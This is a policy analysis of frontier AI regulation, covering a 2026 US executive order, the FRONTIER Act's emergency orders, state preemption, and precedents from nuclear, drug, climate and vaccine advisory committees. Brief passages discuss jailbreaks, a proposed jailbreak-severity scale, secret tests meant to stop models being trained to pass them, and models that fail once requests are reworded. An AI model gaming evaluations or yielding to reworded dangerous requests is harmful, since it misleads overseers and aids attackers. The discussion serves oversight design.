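### The June 2 executive order

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that relied on voluntary cooperation. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access to it and work with officials to choose the first outside users. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to help companies and agencies find and fix software flaws.

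Some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final order rules that out only by stating that its section on frontier models doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. It doesn't change the department's powers under other laws, so the export directive didn't contradict it, though the two seemed inconsistent.

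The order has a narrow technical scope. A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't count as a covered model. Developers also can't see the full test. This secrecy makes it harder to train a model to pass, but it also stops outside scientists from checking whether the test measures anything useful.

The administration finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers have reason to take part even without a legal duty, because they saw what happened to Anthropic. On June 26, another company released a new model first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. A secret framework that companies are afraid to refuse can work like a license, but without the published criteria and appeals that a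 licensing law would normally provide.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would give the secretary of commerce a proper procedure for suspending or restricting a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover everything the developer does with the model, or only certain users or purposes. It would also apply to modified versions of the model and, by default, to later models trained largely on its outputs.

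The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip that if the danger was too close. An order might run like this:

- June 1, 2028: the secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once.
- June 4: the secretary must have sent a copy to Congress.
- June 11: this is the developer's last day to ask for a hearing, and it does so.
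- July 11: the secretary must have held the hearing and ruled on it. The secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and must give the developer the information behind it.
- July 14: the secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order. Without one, the provisional order would lapse on July 16, after 45 days.
- October 12: the final order lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding and renews it.

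If the secretary hadn't ruled on the hearing by July 16, the provisional order would lapse and the secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts. This deadline gives officials a strong reason to hurry, but missing it could put a dangerous model back in use.

Until July 14, the developer could take only constitutional claims to court. After that, it could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to hear the case quickly and could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The secretary would have to publish the final order, with redactions, but not the provisional one.

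Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day. At that rate, the penalties would reach €600 million, the EU maximum in the earlier example, in about two months. Anyone who willfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill defines "imminent" more loosely than ordinary usage does. The term covers any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that exists today and might help someone build a weapon in three years already presents an imminent risk. A court would probably give "imminent" more of its ordinary meaning, but Congress should decide how close the danger has to be.

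The power is also too narrow, because it covers only models above the bill's compute threshold. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the secretary couldn't have suspended those models however dangerous they were. An emergency power doesn't need a compute threshold, because the secretary must already find that the particular model is dangerous.

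The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision appears to respond to the June directive, but it might not have prevented it, because the Commerce Department relied partly on a different legal ground, the risk that the technology would reach foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could again describe a safety concern as an export concern and avoid the hearing, the deadlines and the written finding. Congress could prevent this by applying the procedure to any order that takes a model away from American users.

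### Orders without outside experts

The secretary would have to consult only the under secretary before making a finding, and could ignore the advice. The under secretary would also owe the job to the secretary. An evaluator's referral might start the process, but the secretary wouldn't have to ask the evaluator anything further. The secretary could also choose the hearing officer, who would need no technical knowledge.

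The bill requires a technical assessment only for final orders, not provisional ones, and only if the secretary has already published methods relevant to the finding. The secretary doesn't have to publish any. A secretary who published a method for testing a model's hacking ability would have to apply it before every final order on that subject. Without a published method, a written explanation would be enough. The rule therefore discourages officials from preparing methods that would improve their decisions.

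The secretary should not have to wait for a majority of an expert panel to approve a provisional order if, for example, an AI agent is attacking hospitals. But 45 days is plenty of time for experts to advise afterward. Congress could require three security-cleared members of the bill's expert panels to examine the evidence within a week of a provisional order and give the secretary a written opinion. The secretary could reject their opinion, but would have to explain why in the final order.

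The version of Anthropic's draft bill that Politico published in October would instead require the government to persuade a federal judge that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. This would protect a company from an official who had misread a test or held a grudge. In the Fable case, Anthropic could have shown a judge that Haiku 4.5 wrote the same code.

Federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary before the other side has responded. A more serious problem than delay is that a judge with no technical background would have to decide, perhaps overnight, between the government's experts and the developer's. Judges can appoint their own expert witnesses, but they rarely do. If the government's case depended on a new kind of danger with no track record, the judge might wait for clearer proof.

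The two approaches would fit together well. The secretary could stop a model for ten days without going to court, but would then need a judge's approval to extend the stop. The panel members' opinion would be part of the evidence. This would allow a faster response than Anthropic's draft and much earlier judicial review than the FRONTIER Act.

### Government standards and company standards

Under the state laws, the developer decides what level of danger is too high and how to test for it. The FRONTIER Act would keep company frameworks but let the under secretary set minimum requirements for them and review those requirements every year. For example, the under secretary could require any test of biological risk to include beginners doing practical work.

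The main argument for company standards is that a developer's engineers know how their safeguards work. They can also change a test in an afternoon, while a federal agency must publish a draft rule, take comments and answer them. A bad government rule would make every company repeat the same mistake. Officials can also abuse their discretion over standards. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen restrictions on autonomous weapons, so it is plausible that an administration would use safety rules against a company it dislikes.

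One argument for government standards is that people who have never used a model could die in an attack it made possible, yet they have no say in a company's framework. Competition also pushes developers to relax their limits when a rival is about to release something better. A common minimum would reduce that pressure and make frameworks easier to compare.

Companies sometimes want common standards as well. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes to score each one on four questions:

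- How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does the technique work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

Amazon's discovery would have scored very low on the first question if weaker models really could do the same work. A single prompt that unlocked all of Mythos's hacking abilities, and that anyone could copy from a website, would score high on all four. With an agreed scale, officials in June could have asked how severe the problem was before deciding what to do.

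The scale would be a good starting point for a public standard, but the companies shouldn't have final authority over it. They have an interest in rating their own failures as minor, and the four scores don't determine how severe a jailbreak must be to justify taking a model offline. The under secretary could adopt a version after public comment and have an expert panel revise the technical parts every few months. Anthropic itself wants such rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers.

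### Federal law and the states

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Lori Trahan's office says the intended targets are the California, New York and Illinois laws. But a state could argue that "new" means enacted after the federal law, in which case California's SB 53 would survive. A developer would reply that the bill also bars states from enforcing such obligations, so it must cover existing laws.

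States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. California's whistleblower protections would probably also survive, because the bill displaces rules about what developers disclose, not how they treat their employees.

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. According to Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. DWT considers the New York and California frontier laws prime targets for a similar challenge.

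Supporters of preemption can point out that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If states demand different tests, the strictest large state in effect makes national policy, although people elsewhere never voted for its legislature. No state can match the federal government's classified intelligence and weapons scientists, either. The differences between state laws are modest at present. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. But dozens of other states could add their own requirements, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* already describes parts of New York's law as a marked departure from California's.

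Opponents reply that the states have passed laws while Congress hasn't. Illinois required audits while federal negotiators were still arguing about them. A second regulator is useful if the first one fails, and the FRONTIER Act's under secretary might have no money or staff and report to someone who dislikes regulation. Duplication is a smaller problem than it seems, because California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's. Congress could therefore remove much of the extra paperwork by creating a good federal standard.

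In return, the bill would let state attorneys general receive federal incident reports and sue for federal penalties. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could perhaps sue it and settle cheaply.

The timing is a more urgent problem because the section on state laws would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. If that happened on March 1, 2027, and courts read the section to cover existing laws, California would lose its power to enforce framework and incident-reporting duties that day. The federal reporting system might not open until August 28, and developers wouldn't need a federal framework until March 1, 2028. For up to a year, large developers would have no legal duty in the United States to publish or follow a framework. Congress could avoid this by keeping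 each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

Trahan's planned revision, which would displace only weaker state laws, answers many of the opponents' objections but would leave courts to decide what "weaker" means. For example, Illinois sets a higher penalty than the bill for a single repeat violation, but the bill's penalties grow every day. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would be more workable than ranking whole statutes.

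Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported in October that, after safety advocates objected, the company called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from regulating three areas, none of which clearly includes orders to shut down a model. The bill's exclusive emergency procedure would bind only federal officials. California could therefore lose its reporting rules and still create the emergency shutdown power that Governor Newsom's advisers recommended, unless a court found that this power conflicted with the federal scheme.

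State reporting requirements are easier to justify than state shutdown orders. Sending California an extra report takes a developer a few hours and gives another set of officials a chance to notice a danger. A state shutdown order could affect people everywhere, as the June directive did when Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. A company can check a user's location more easily than their nationality, but an order against development at a California laboratory would stop the model for every customer in the world. If Congress wants a single national decision-maker, emergency orders are the best candidate, provided the federal official has the staff and expert advice to use the power well.

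## Expert committees in nuclear power and medicines

Two American regulators have long used outside experts to examine individual products before the public is exposed to them. A statute requires a committee of reactor specialists to review every application to build or operate a nuclear power plant. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, chooses which drugs to send to its committees. Neither regulator has to follow its experts' advice.

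### Why Congress made reactor reviews compulsory

The Atomic Energy Commission originally set up the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) for its own use. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) traces the committee's statutory status to a dispute over one reactor.

In January 1956 a consortium of utilities that included Detroit Edison applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) told the Atomic Energy Commission that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. In August the commission voted three to one to grant a construction permit anyway, on condition that the consortium resolve the safety concerns before operating the plant.

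The public wasn't supposed to see the committee's advice. Congress learned of it because Thomas Murray, the commissioner who voted no, shared its conclusions with the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy. The commission refused to give the report to Michigan's governor and offered it to Congress only in confidence. Labor unions challenged the permit and eventually lost.

In October 1966, after the plant had opened, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. ACRS hadn't predicted this failure, but the accident fits its complaint that nobody yet knew enough about such reactors.

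In 1957 Congress wrote the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) into the Atomic Energy Act. The committee had to review every application for a commercial power reactor, and its reports had to be public except for classified material. The Atomic Energy Commission had objected that experts would be less candid if outsiders could read their advice. Congressional staff replied that it was unreasonable to think scientists would change their findings for that reason. An insurance executive who supported the committee worried that public controversy might discourage people from serving on it.

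Congress relaxed the law in 1962, after the committee's workload grew. Since then, ACRS has reviewed changes to existing permits and licenses only when the commission thinks it advisable.

### Members, staff and access

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor safety in 1975, appoints up to 15 members to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) for four-year terms. They work part-time, for at most 130 days a year. In fiscal 2023, the committee's 12 members cost $836,000 in total, and the 23 federal staff who supported them cost about $4 million. The EU's AI panel has five times as many members, but ACRS had almost two full-time staff per member.

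Members read the NRC staff's draft safety evaluation and the company's documents, including confidential ones. This access gives the committee a big advantage over the EU panel, where usually only three people can read a company's documents. The committee closes the parts of its meetings that deal with trade secrets. Over four recent fiscal years, 55 percent of its meetings were fully open, 38 percent partly open and 7 percent closed, according to Bowen and colleagues.

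If ACRS recommends changes, the NRC staff publish a response explaining what they will do or why they disagree. The commissioners settle any remaining dispute.

### A review from application to letter

In March 2024 TerraPower applied to build a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. No American power plant of this type was operating, so the committee had plenty to examine. ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* and Power Magazine's *A Historic First* give most of the dates:

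- June 2024 to June 2025: ACRS reports separately on TerraPower's design criteria and its methods for qualifying fuel, planning for emergencies and estimating radioactive releases.
- September 11, 2025: members meet the NRC staff in a closed session.
- October 8–9 and 21–23: a subcommittee questions the staff and the company.
- November 5–6: the full committee completes its review.
- November 16: ACRS sends the NRC's chairman a public letter supporting the permit.
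- December: the staff issue their final safety evaluation.
- March 4, 2026: the commissioners vote unanimously to authorize the permit, which the staff issue five days later.

ACRS took 39 days from the first subcommittee meeting to the letter, while the whole process took almost two years. The committee concentrated on the new features. Earlier sodium-cooled designs had containment structures with strict limits on leaks. TerraPower proposed a set of barriers that would be allowed to leak more, because its calculations showed that accidents would release less radioactive material. The committee thought the company could probably justify this, but wanted to see the completed accident analyses before the plant operates.

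The committee also listed weaknesses the company still had to deal with. Sodium burns in air and the fires are difficult to fight, so it wanted better models of how a fire would spread. It considered the heat exchanger between the sodium and the plant's molten salt one of the least mature parts of the design.

TerraPower learned from the letter, years in advance, what it will have to prove to get an operating license, but the letter didn't change the commission's decision. ACRS could support construction despite these open questions because the law requires a second review before the reactor starts operating.

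### How much difference the committee makes

NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, changed its design after ACRS raised concerns. Its reactor uses boron dissolved in the cooling water to help control the chain reaction. In some accidents, steam could condense into water without boron, dilute the coolant and allow the reaction to restart. In 2020 ACRS concluded that the design was safe enough overall but asked to look at this problem again. NuScale had altered the design when it applied for approval of a more powerful version in 2022, and the committee was satisfied.

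According to the committee's own report for fiscal 2023, the NRC had fully adopted or would fully adopt about 85 percent of the committee's recommendations that year, and the rest in part. That figure probably overstates the committee's influence, since the staff might have made some of the changes anyway. Many reviews also produce no recommendations. Of the six early permits for reactor sites that the NRC has issued since 2000, ACRS asked for changes to only one, where it wanted the staff to explain more clearly the danger from explosions on the Mississippi River.

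The nuclear industry's trade group calls the reviews lengthy and often redundant. Bowen and colleagues, who include a former NRC chairman, found that the reviews took only about 3 to 11 percent of total licensing time. They estimate an average cost of $183,000 to $245,000 per report, but this excludes the time applicants and NRC staff spend preparing for meetings and answering questions, which could double the cost. That seems a low cost for reviewing a first-of-its-kind reactor, but it is harder to justify for the tenth copy of an approved design.

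### Cuts to the committee in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum required by law. The order also requires the committee to focus its reviews of license applications on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

The order couldn't repeal the 1957 statute, so ACRS still had to review Kemmerer. The committee's other duties were easier to remove. NRC regulations, but not the statute, required ACRS to review every request to extend a plant's license. After the order, the NRC exempted two plants, Perry in Ohio and Clinton in Illinois, from that requirement.

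On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a rule that would make many of the cuts permanent. It takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by December 17, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule ends the automatic review of license extensions and the reviews of NRC safety research that the committee conducts every three years. It also removes the committee's right to propose a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days.

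The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that the change focuses the committee's expertise "where it matters most", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Ending automatic reviews of license extensions is reasonable, because the NRC had approved 89 extensions by July 2025 and the process is now routine. Other cuts are harder to defend. The rule excludes off-site emergency planning from the committee's reviews. In 1966 the committee warned that the industry was neglecting emergency planning, and the government eventually set minimum requirements for it.

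The savings are also small, at roughly $390,000 a year. The rule sets a minimum of seven members, and nine now serve. ACRS (2026) lists more than seven fields in which the committee needs expertise, including nuclear fuels, reactor physics, earthquake engineering and digital controls. A committee of seven would need members who each cover several fields, or would lack expertise in some of them.

A separate February 2025 order restricts what agencies can share publicly about rules they are drafting. Bowen and colleagues feared that this would keep draft safety rules from ACRS, which normally has to meet in public. ACRS minutes show that members discussed two such drafts with NRC staff in closed sessions that fall, so the experts still had access but the public couldn't hear their views.

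The Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, which would write the 2025 order's limits on ACRS into law, has passed the House and awaits action in the Senate, The Vanguard USA reports. Under an earlier discussion draft, the committee would have reviewed only the applications the NRC chose to send it. *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from Rep. Harshbarger's office, argues that Congress wrote the 1957 law for a regulator with little technical capacity of its own, and that the NRC has since acquired plenty.

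### How a drug reaches an FDA committee

The FDA has separate committees for fields such as cancer, heart disease and psychiatry. It tends to consult one when a drug is the first of its kind, when the evidence is hard to interpret or when the decision is likely to be controversial. A 2007 law requires the agency either to refer a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or to explain in its decision letter why it didn't. A short explanation takes much less work than a meeting, so the law puts little pressure on the agency to consult a committee.

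Before each meeting, the FDA checks members' investments, research grants and consulting work for ties to the drug's maker and its competitors. The criminal law on federal advisers' financial conflicts also applies to members, and when the FDA waives it for one of them, the agency must publish the waiver and its reasons. Committees usually include a nonvoting industry representative. In April 2025 the agency announced that, where the law allows, it would stop appointing drug company employees as members.

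At the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers present their evidence, and members of the public can speak. The committee members then vote on questions written by the agency, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. They vote simultaneously so that no one is swayed by another's vote, and then each explains their choice.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

The FDA can disagree with its committees, and researchers have measured how often it does. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied drugs, medical devices and other products in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015*. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) studied only drugs in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010–2021*.

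| | Zhang and colleagues | Daval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2008–2015 | 2010–2021 |
| Sample | 376 meetings with votes | 409 meetings, with or without votes |
| FDA acted as the committee advised | 78% | 88% |
| When they differed | FDA was stricter in 75% of cases | For new drugs, FDA approved 33% after a negative vote and turned down 3% after a positive one |

The studies reach opposite conclusions about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers. This is probably partly because Zhang and colleagues included many decisions about the safety of products already on sale, on which the FDA and its advisers disagreed more often. In addition, Daval and colleagues followed each drug until late 2022, which gave companies time to win approval after an early rejection.

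Neither percentage measures how much influence the committees have. The FDA might have rejected most of the drugs that got negative votes even without a committee's advice. Members also read the agency's own analysis before they vote, so the FDA may be influencing them. But the FDA mostly refers difficult cases, and 88 percent agreement is more impressive on those than it would be on routine ones. Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement was more likely when the committee itself was divided, which suggests that the agency considers the margin of the vote as well as the result.

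The FDA now asks for advice much less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings of drug committees in 2012, but 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug center, said he wanted to move away from meetings on individual drugs, KFF Health News reported. He pointed out that the FDA had begun to publish its rejection letters. Those letters are useful, but they appear after the decision and contain only the agency's own reasoning.

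In 2025 the agency also convened panels outside the committee system, on subjects such as hormone treatment for menopause. It picked the speakers without the usual public process for balancing a panel and checking for conflicts of interest. If consulting a committee is optional, an agency can replace it with a panel more likely to agree with the agency.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis suggested that they would fail. With more data, one trial showed that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22 percent, or 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

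In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021.

The agency based its approval on a different argument. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it improves something measurable that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid, and the FDA decided that this met the standard. But its officials had told the committee that they weren't using amyloid in this way, so the members never voted on that argument.

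Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the Daval study. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year, then halved the price after poor sales. Several leading hospitals refused to give patients the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to people in clinical trials. Congressional investigators criticized the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen. The company abandoned the drug in 2024.

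The vote couldn't stop the approval, but it gave hospitals and insurers a clear public reason to hesitate. It's hard to tell how much the vote mattered, since they could also read the trial results and the doubts of the FDA's statisticians. Still, most doctors don't have time to reanalyze two trials, and a vote of ten to none is easy to understand. In Michigan in 1956, outsiders didn't know the experts' advice until a commissioner disclosed it.

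The FDA's reasoning about amyloid was plausible. A similar drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a later trial, and in 2023 the FDA's committee voted six to none that the trial confirmed a benefit. This doesn't justify the aducanumab decision, because the agency could have put the amyloid argument to the committee before relying on it.

### Compulsory or optional referral

Compulsory review protects the experts' role when the regulator or the president would prefer not to hear from them. The 2025 executive order removed much of the ACRS's work under regulations but left its statutory duty in place. The FDA, by contrast, was able to cut its drug committee meetings by more than half without a new law.

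The drawback is that experts spend time on routine cases. Bowen and colleagues would let ACRS itself, not the commissioners, decide which reviews are unnecessary. They point out that commissioners have less technical breadth than the committee and would probably take advice from staff who may not want their work checked. In 1962 a lawyer for General Electric, which builds reactors, proposed much the same thing for the same reason. Leaving the choice to ACRS has a further advantage now that a president has fired an NRC commissioner without giving a cause, because commissioners who fear for their jobs might avoid sending the committee a politically important project.

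Experts could also decline too many reviews, especially if they are busy or their budget is shrinking. A frontier AI law could reduce that risk by requiring a public reason for every refusal and allowing a third of the members to insist on a review. The FRONTIER Act's panels would have neither protection.

### What differs for AI

Reactor and drug committees each have an agreed way to judge safety, even when members disagree about the result, but an AI panel would have no method as settled. Drug companies normally have to show a benefit in controlled trials. The method TerraPower used sets stricter limits on radiation doses for more likely accidents.

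Most AI tests, like the amyloid measurements, measure something convenient that may not predict what people care about. A model might refuse 99 percent of dangerous requests in a test and still help an attacker who keeps rewording the request. An AI panel should therefore be able to add its own questions to the regulator's. In the aducanumab case, this power would have let committee members ask whether lower amyloid was a good enough reason for approval.

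Independent experts are also scarcer in frontier AI than in medicine. The FDA can look for an Alzheimer's specialist in dozens of university hospitals, while much of the knowledge about frontier models is held inside a few companies. Published conflict-of-interest waivers, like the FDA's, would let a panel hear from former employees who still own shares in a developer. They could, for example, explain a training method without voting on the model.

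The hardest difference to handle is that AI systems change faster. A reactor design changes little once the plant is running, and a drug's active ingredient stays the same. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a new filter 22 days after its release. A review as fast as the one for Kemmerer would have had 17 days left at that point, and the safeguards under review would already have been out of date. The workload could also be larger. If ten developers each released three important models a year, a panel would face 30 reviews, compared with the 22 reports that ACRS wrote in fiscal 2023 with its 23 staff.

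An AI panel could save time by copying what ACRS did before the main Kemmerer review. It could examine a developer's testing methods, monitoring and containment in advance, and publish its opinion of each. Members would then need to review only what had changed in each new model and any surprising test results. For the largest training runs, a law could also copy the two stages of reactor licensing, with one review before training starts and another before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses the model.

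## Expert bodies in climate policy, vaccines, biosecurity and spaceflight

Laws in other fields have given some expert bodies more power than the nuclear and drug committees, and others less. In Britain, a minister who departs from the Climate Change Committee's advice on a carbon budget must publish reasons, and the national vaccine committee can sometimes oblige a minister to act. In the United States, the health secretary dismissed an entire vaccine committee in 2025. A biosecurity board did not review two dangerous experiments until scientists had finished them, and NASA's safety panel warned about the space shuttle but could not make the agency heed its warnings.

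### Britain's carbon budgets and the duty to respond

A carbon budget caps the United Kingdom's greenhouse gas emissions over five years. Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, the Climate Change Committee must recommend a level for each budget and publish its advice and reasons. Under section 9, the minister can choose a different level but must then publish a statement explaining why.

ekavc's *Thinking through the UK’s seventh carbon budget*, a newsletter article, gives the main dates for the budget covering 2038 to 2042:

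- February 2025: the committee recommends a limit of 535 million tonnes.
- September 2025: at the government's invitation, a committee of MPs opens an inquiry.
- March 4, 2026: the MPs recommend adopting the advised level.
- June 2: Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, puts a draft order before Parliament and replies to the MPs.
- June 23: the House of Lords debates the order, and Conservative motions regretting it fail.
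- June 24: Parliament passes the budget, six days before the legal deadline.

The limit works out at 107 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of the country's 2025 emissions, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). Miliband confirmed in a statement that the government had accepted the committee's figure (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 2nd June 2026*, 2026), so he didn't have to justify a different one.

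It's hard to know whether ministers would have chosen a weaker limit without the duty to explain. But the duty makes the committee's figure the default, and a minister who wants a different one has to defend it against the committee's published analysis. Accepting the figure also required little of ministers in the short run, because the budget doesn't start until 2038.

Ministers have been much less willing to accept advice about what to do now. The committee reports to Parliament on progress every summer, and the government must normally reply by October 15. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) covers the replies to the reports from 2009 to 2020. The government answered 592 of the committee's 700 recommendations and accepted 23 percent of those it answered. It accepted only 2 percent of that 23 percent in full, or about three recommendations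 in 12 years.

The government rejected 47 percent of the recommendations on cutting emissions that it answered and gave a noncommittal reply to another 31 percent, according to CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research. On adapting to climate change, the government was nearly five times more likely to accept a repeated recommendation than a new one. The acceptance rate is an awkward measure of success because recommendations without numerical targets were accepted more often, so a committee could raise its rate by making vaguer recommendations.

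Dudley and colleagues measured written acceptance and left delivery for later research, so there is no good count of how often the government accepted advice and then failed to carry it out. The committee's assessment of the government's plans gives a partial answer. In 2021 the government accepted the advised level for the sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. Five years later, the committee found credible plans, or plans with only some risks, for about three-fifths of the emission cuts the budget requires. Britain has a better record on earlier budgets, having met the first three, and is well on track to meet the fourth.

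The rule for carbon budgets is stronger than the one for progress reports because it requires a single number by a fixed date. A minister can answer a progress report by promising to keep a problem under review. Ministers can also issue an order extending the deadline for their reply. The UK government (2023) answered the 2022 report on March 30, 2023, more than five months after the usual date.

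A frontier AI law could apply the carbon budget rule to compute thresholds. If experts recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations, the regulator would have to adopt it or publish its reasons for choosing another figure within, say, 60 days, and couldn't just promise to study the matter.

The climate committee also has some protection from ministers who dislike its advice. The governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland jointly appoint the chair and five to eight other members. Schedule 1 to the Act lists the grounds for removing them, such as long absence, bankruptcy or being unfit for the job. Ministers can give the committee directions about its work but not about the content of its advice.

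Ministers still control the UK Climate Change Committee's grants, and Parliament can repeal the whole Climate Change Act. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, has pledged to repeal it if she becomes prime minister, according to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean*.

### Binding advice on vaccines in England

Britain's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) can go further and oblige the health secretary to provide a vaccine in England. Under regulations from the Department of Health (2009), the minister must arrange, as far as is reasonably practicable, to carry out a recommendation that meets all these conditions:

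- It concerns a new national vaccination program or a change to an existing one.
- It comes from the full committee, not a subcommittee.
- It answers a question that the minister referred to the committee.
- An assessment shows that it is cost-effective.
- It doesn't concern vaccination for travel or work.

*The United Kingdom Joint Committee on Vaccination* explains that the committee's other decisions are only advisory. A minister can therefore avoid a binding answer by not putting the question to the committee.

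The meningitis B vaccine shows how the process works. A subcommittee had already met four times to study it when the health secretary asked for a recommendation in June 2013, according to the JCVI. In March 2014 the full committee recommended vaccinating babies if the government could buy the vaccine at a cost-effective price. The government reached a deal with the manufacturer a year later, and babies began receiving the vaccine in September 2015, 27 months after the health secretary's request.

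Without the condition about price, the manufacturer could have charged far more, knowing that the minister had a legal duty to provide its product.

Binding advice suits vaccines because health economists have a standard way to compare a program's cost with the years of healthy life it adds. Experts have no comparable measure of whether a frontier model is safe enough. A law could still make an AI panel's advice binding on narrower technical questions, such as whether a proposed test measures the practical help a model gives with making a pathogen. The panel should be able to raise such questions itself, since a regulator that expects an inconvenient answer has a reason not to ask.

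### The dismissal of America's vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) makes vaccine recommendations to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its recommendations also affect which vaccines most private health plans must cover without charge. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine activist before he took office, dismissed all 17 members and began appointing replacements.

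The new committee weakened the recommendations for COVID-19 shots and for hepatitis B vaccination of newborns. On January 5, 2026, the CDC also cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children, according to the Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026).

Medical groups led by the American Academy of Pediatrics had sued, and on March 16 Judge Brian Murphy ruled that the government had probably acted unlawfully. He suspended 13 appointments, every vote the new committee had taken, and the January changes, according to Groom Law Group's *Court Stays the Updated Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*.

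Murphy concluded that Kennedy had not met the 1972 advisory committee law's requirement for balance, which courts had rarely enforced. He also criticized Kennedy for skipping the "rigorous screening" that new members had gone through for decades, according to BioSpace's *Kennedy’s Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge*.

The order didn't reinstate the 17 dismissed members, so the committee had too few members to vote. The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. In its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), the US Justice Department complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At a hearing on October 6, some of the appeals judges also had doubts. Chief Judge David Barron said the order didn't explain the legal basis for blocking the appointees.

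The committee did not meet between the ruling and that hearing. Kennedy has not seated replacements, though the CDC has opened nominations, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. The committee's older recommendations still apply, but it can't recommend new vaccines. In August 2026 the FDA approved a Moderna flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. Medicare covers it, but private insurers don't have to, so some patients have paid for it themselves. In states where pharmacists can give only vaccines the committee recommends, drugstores may not be able to offer it.

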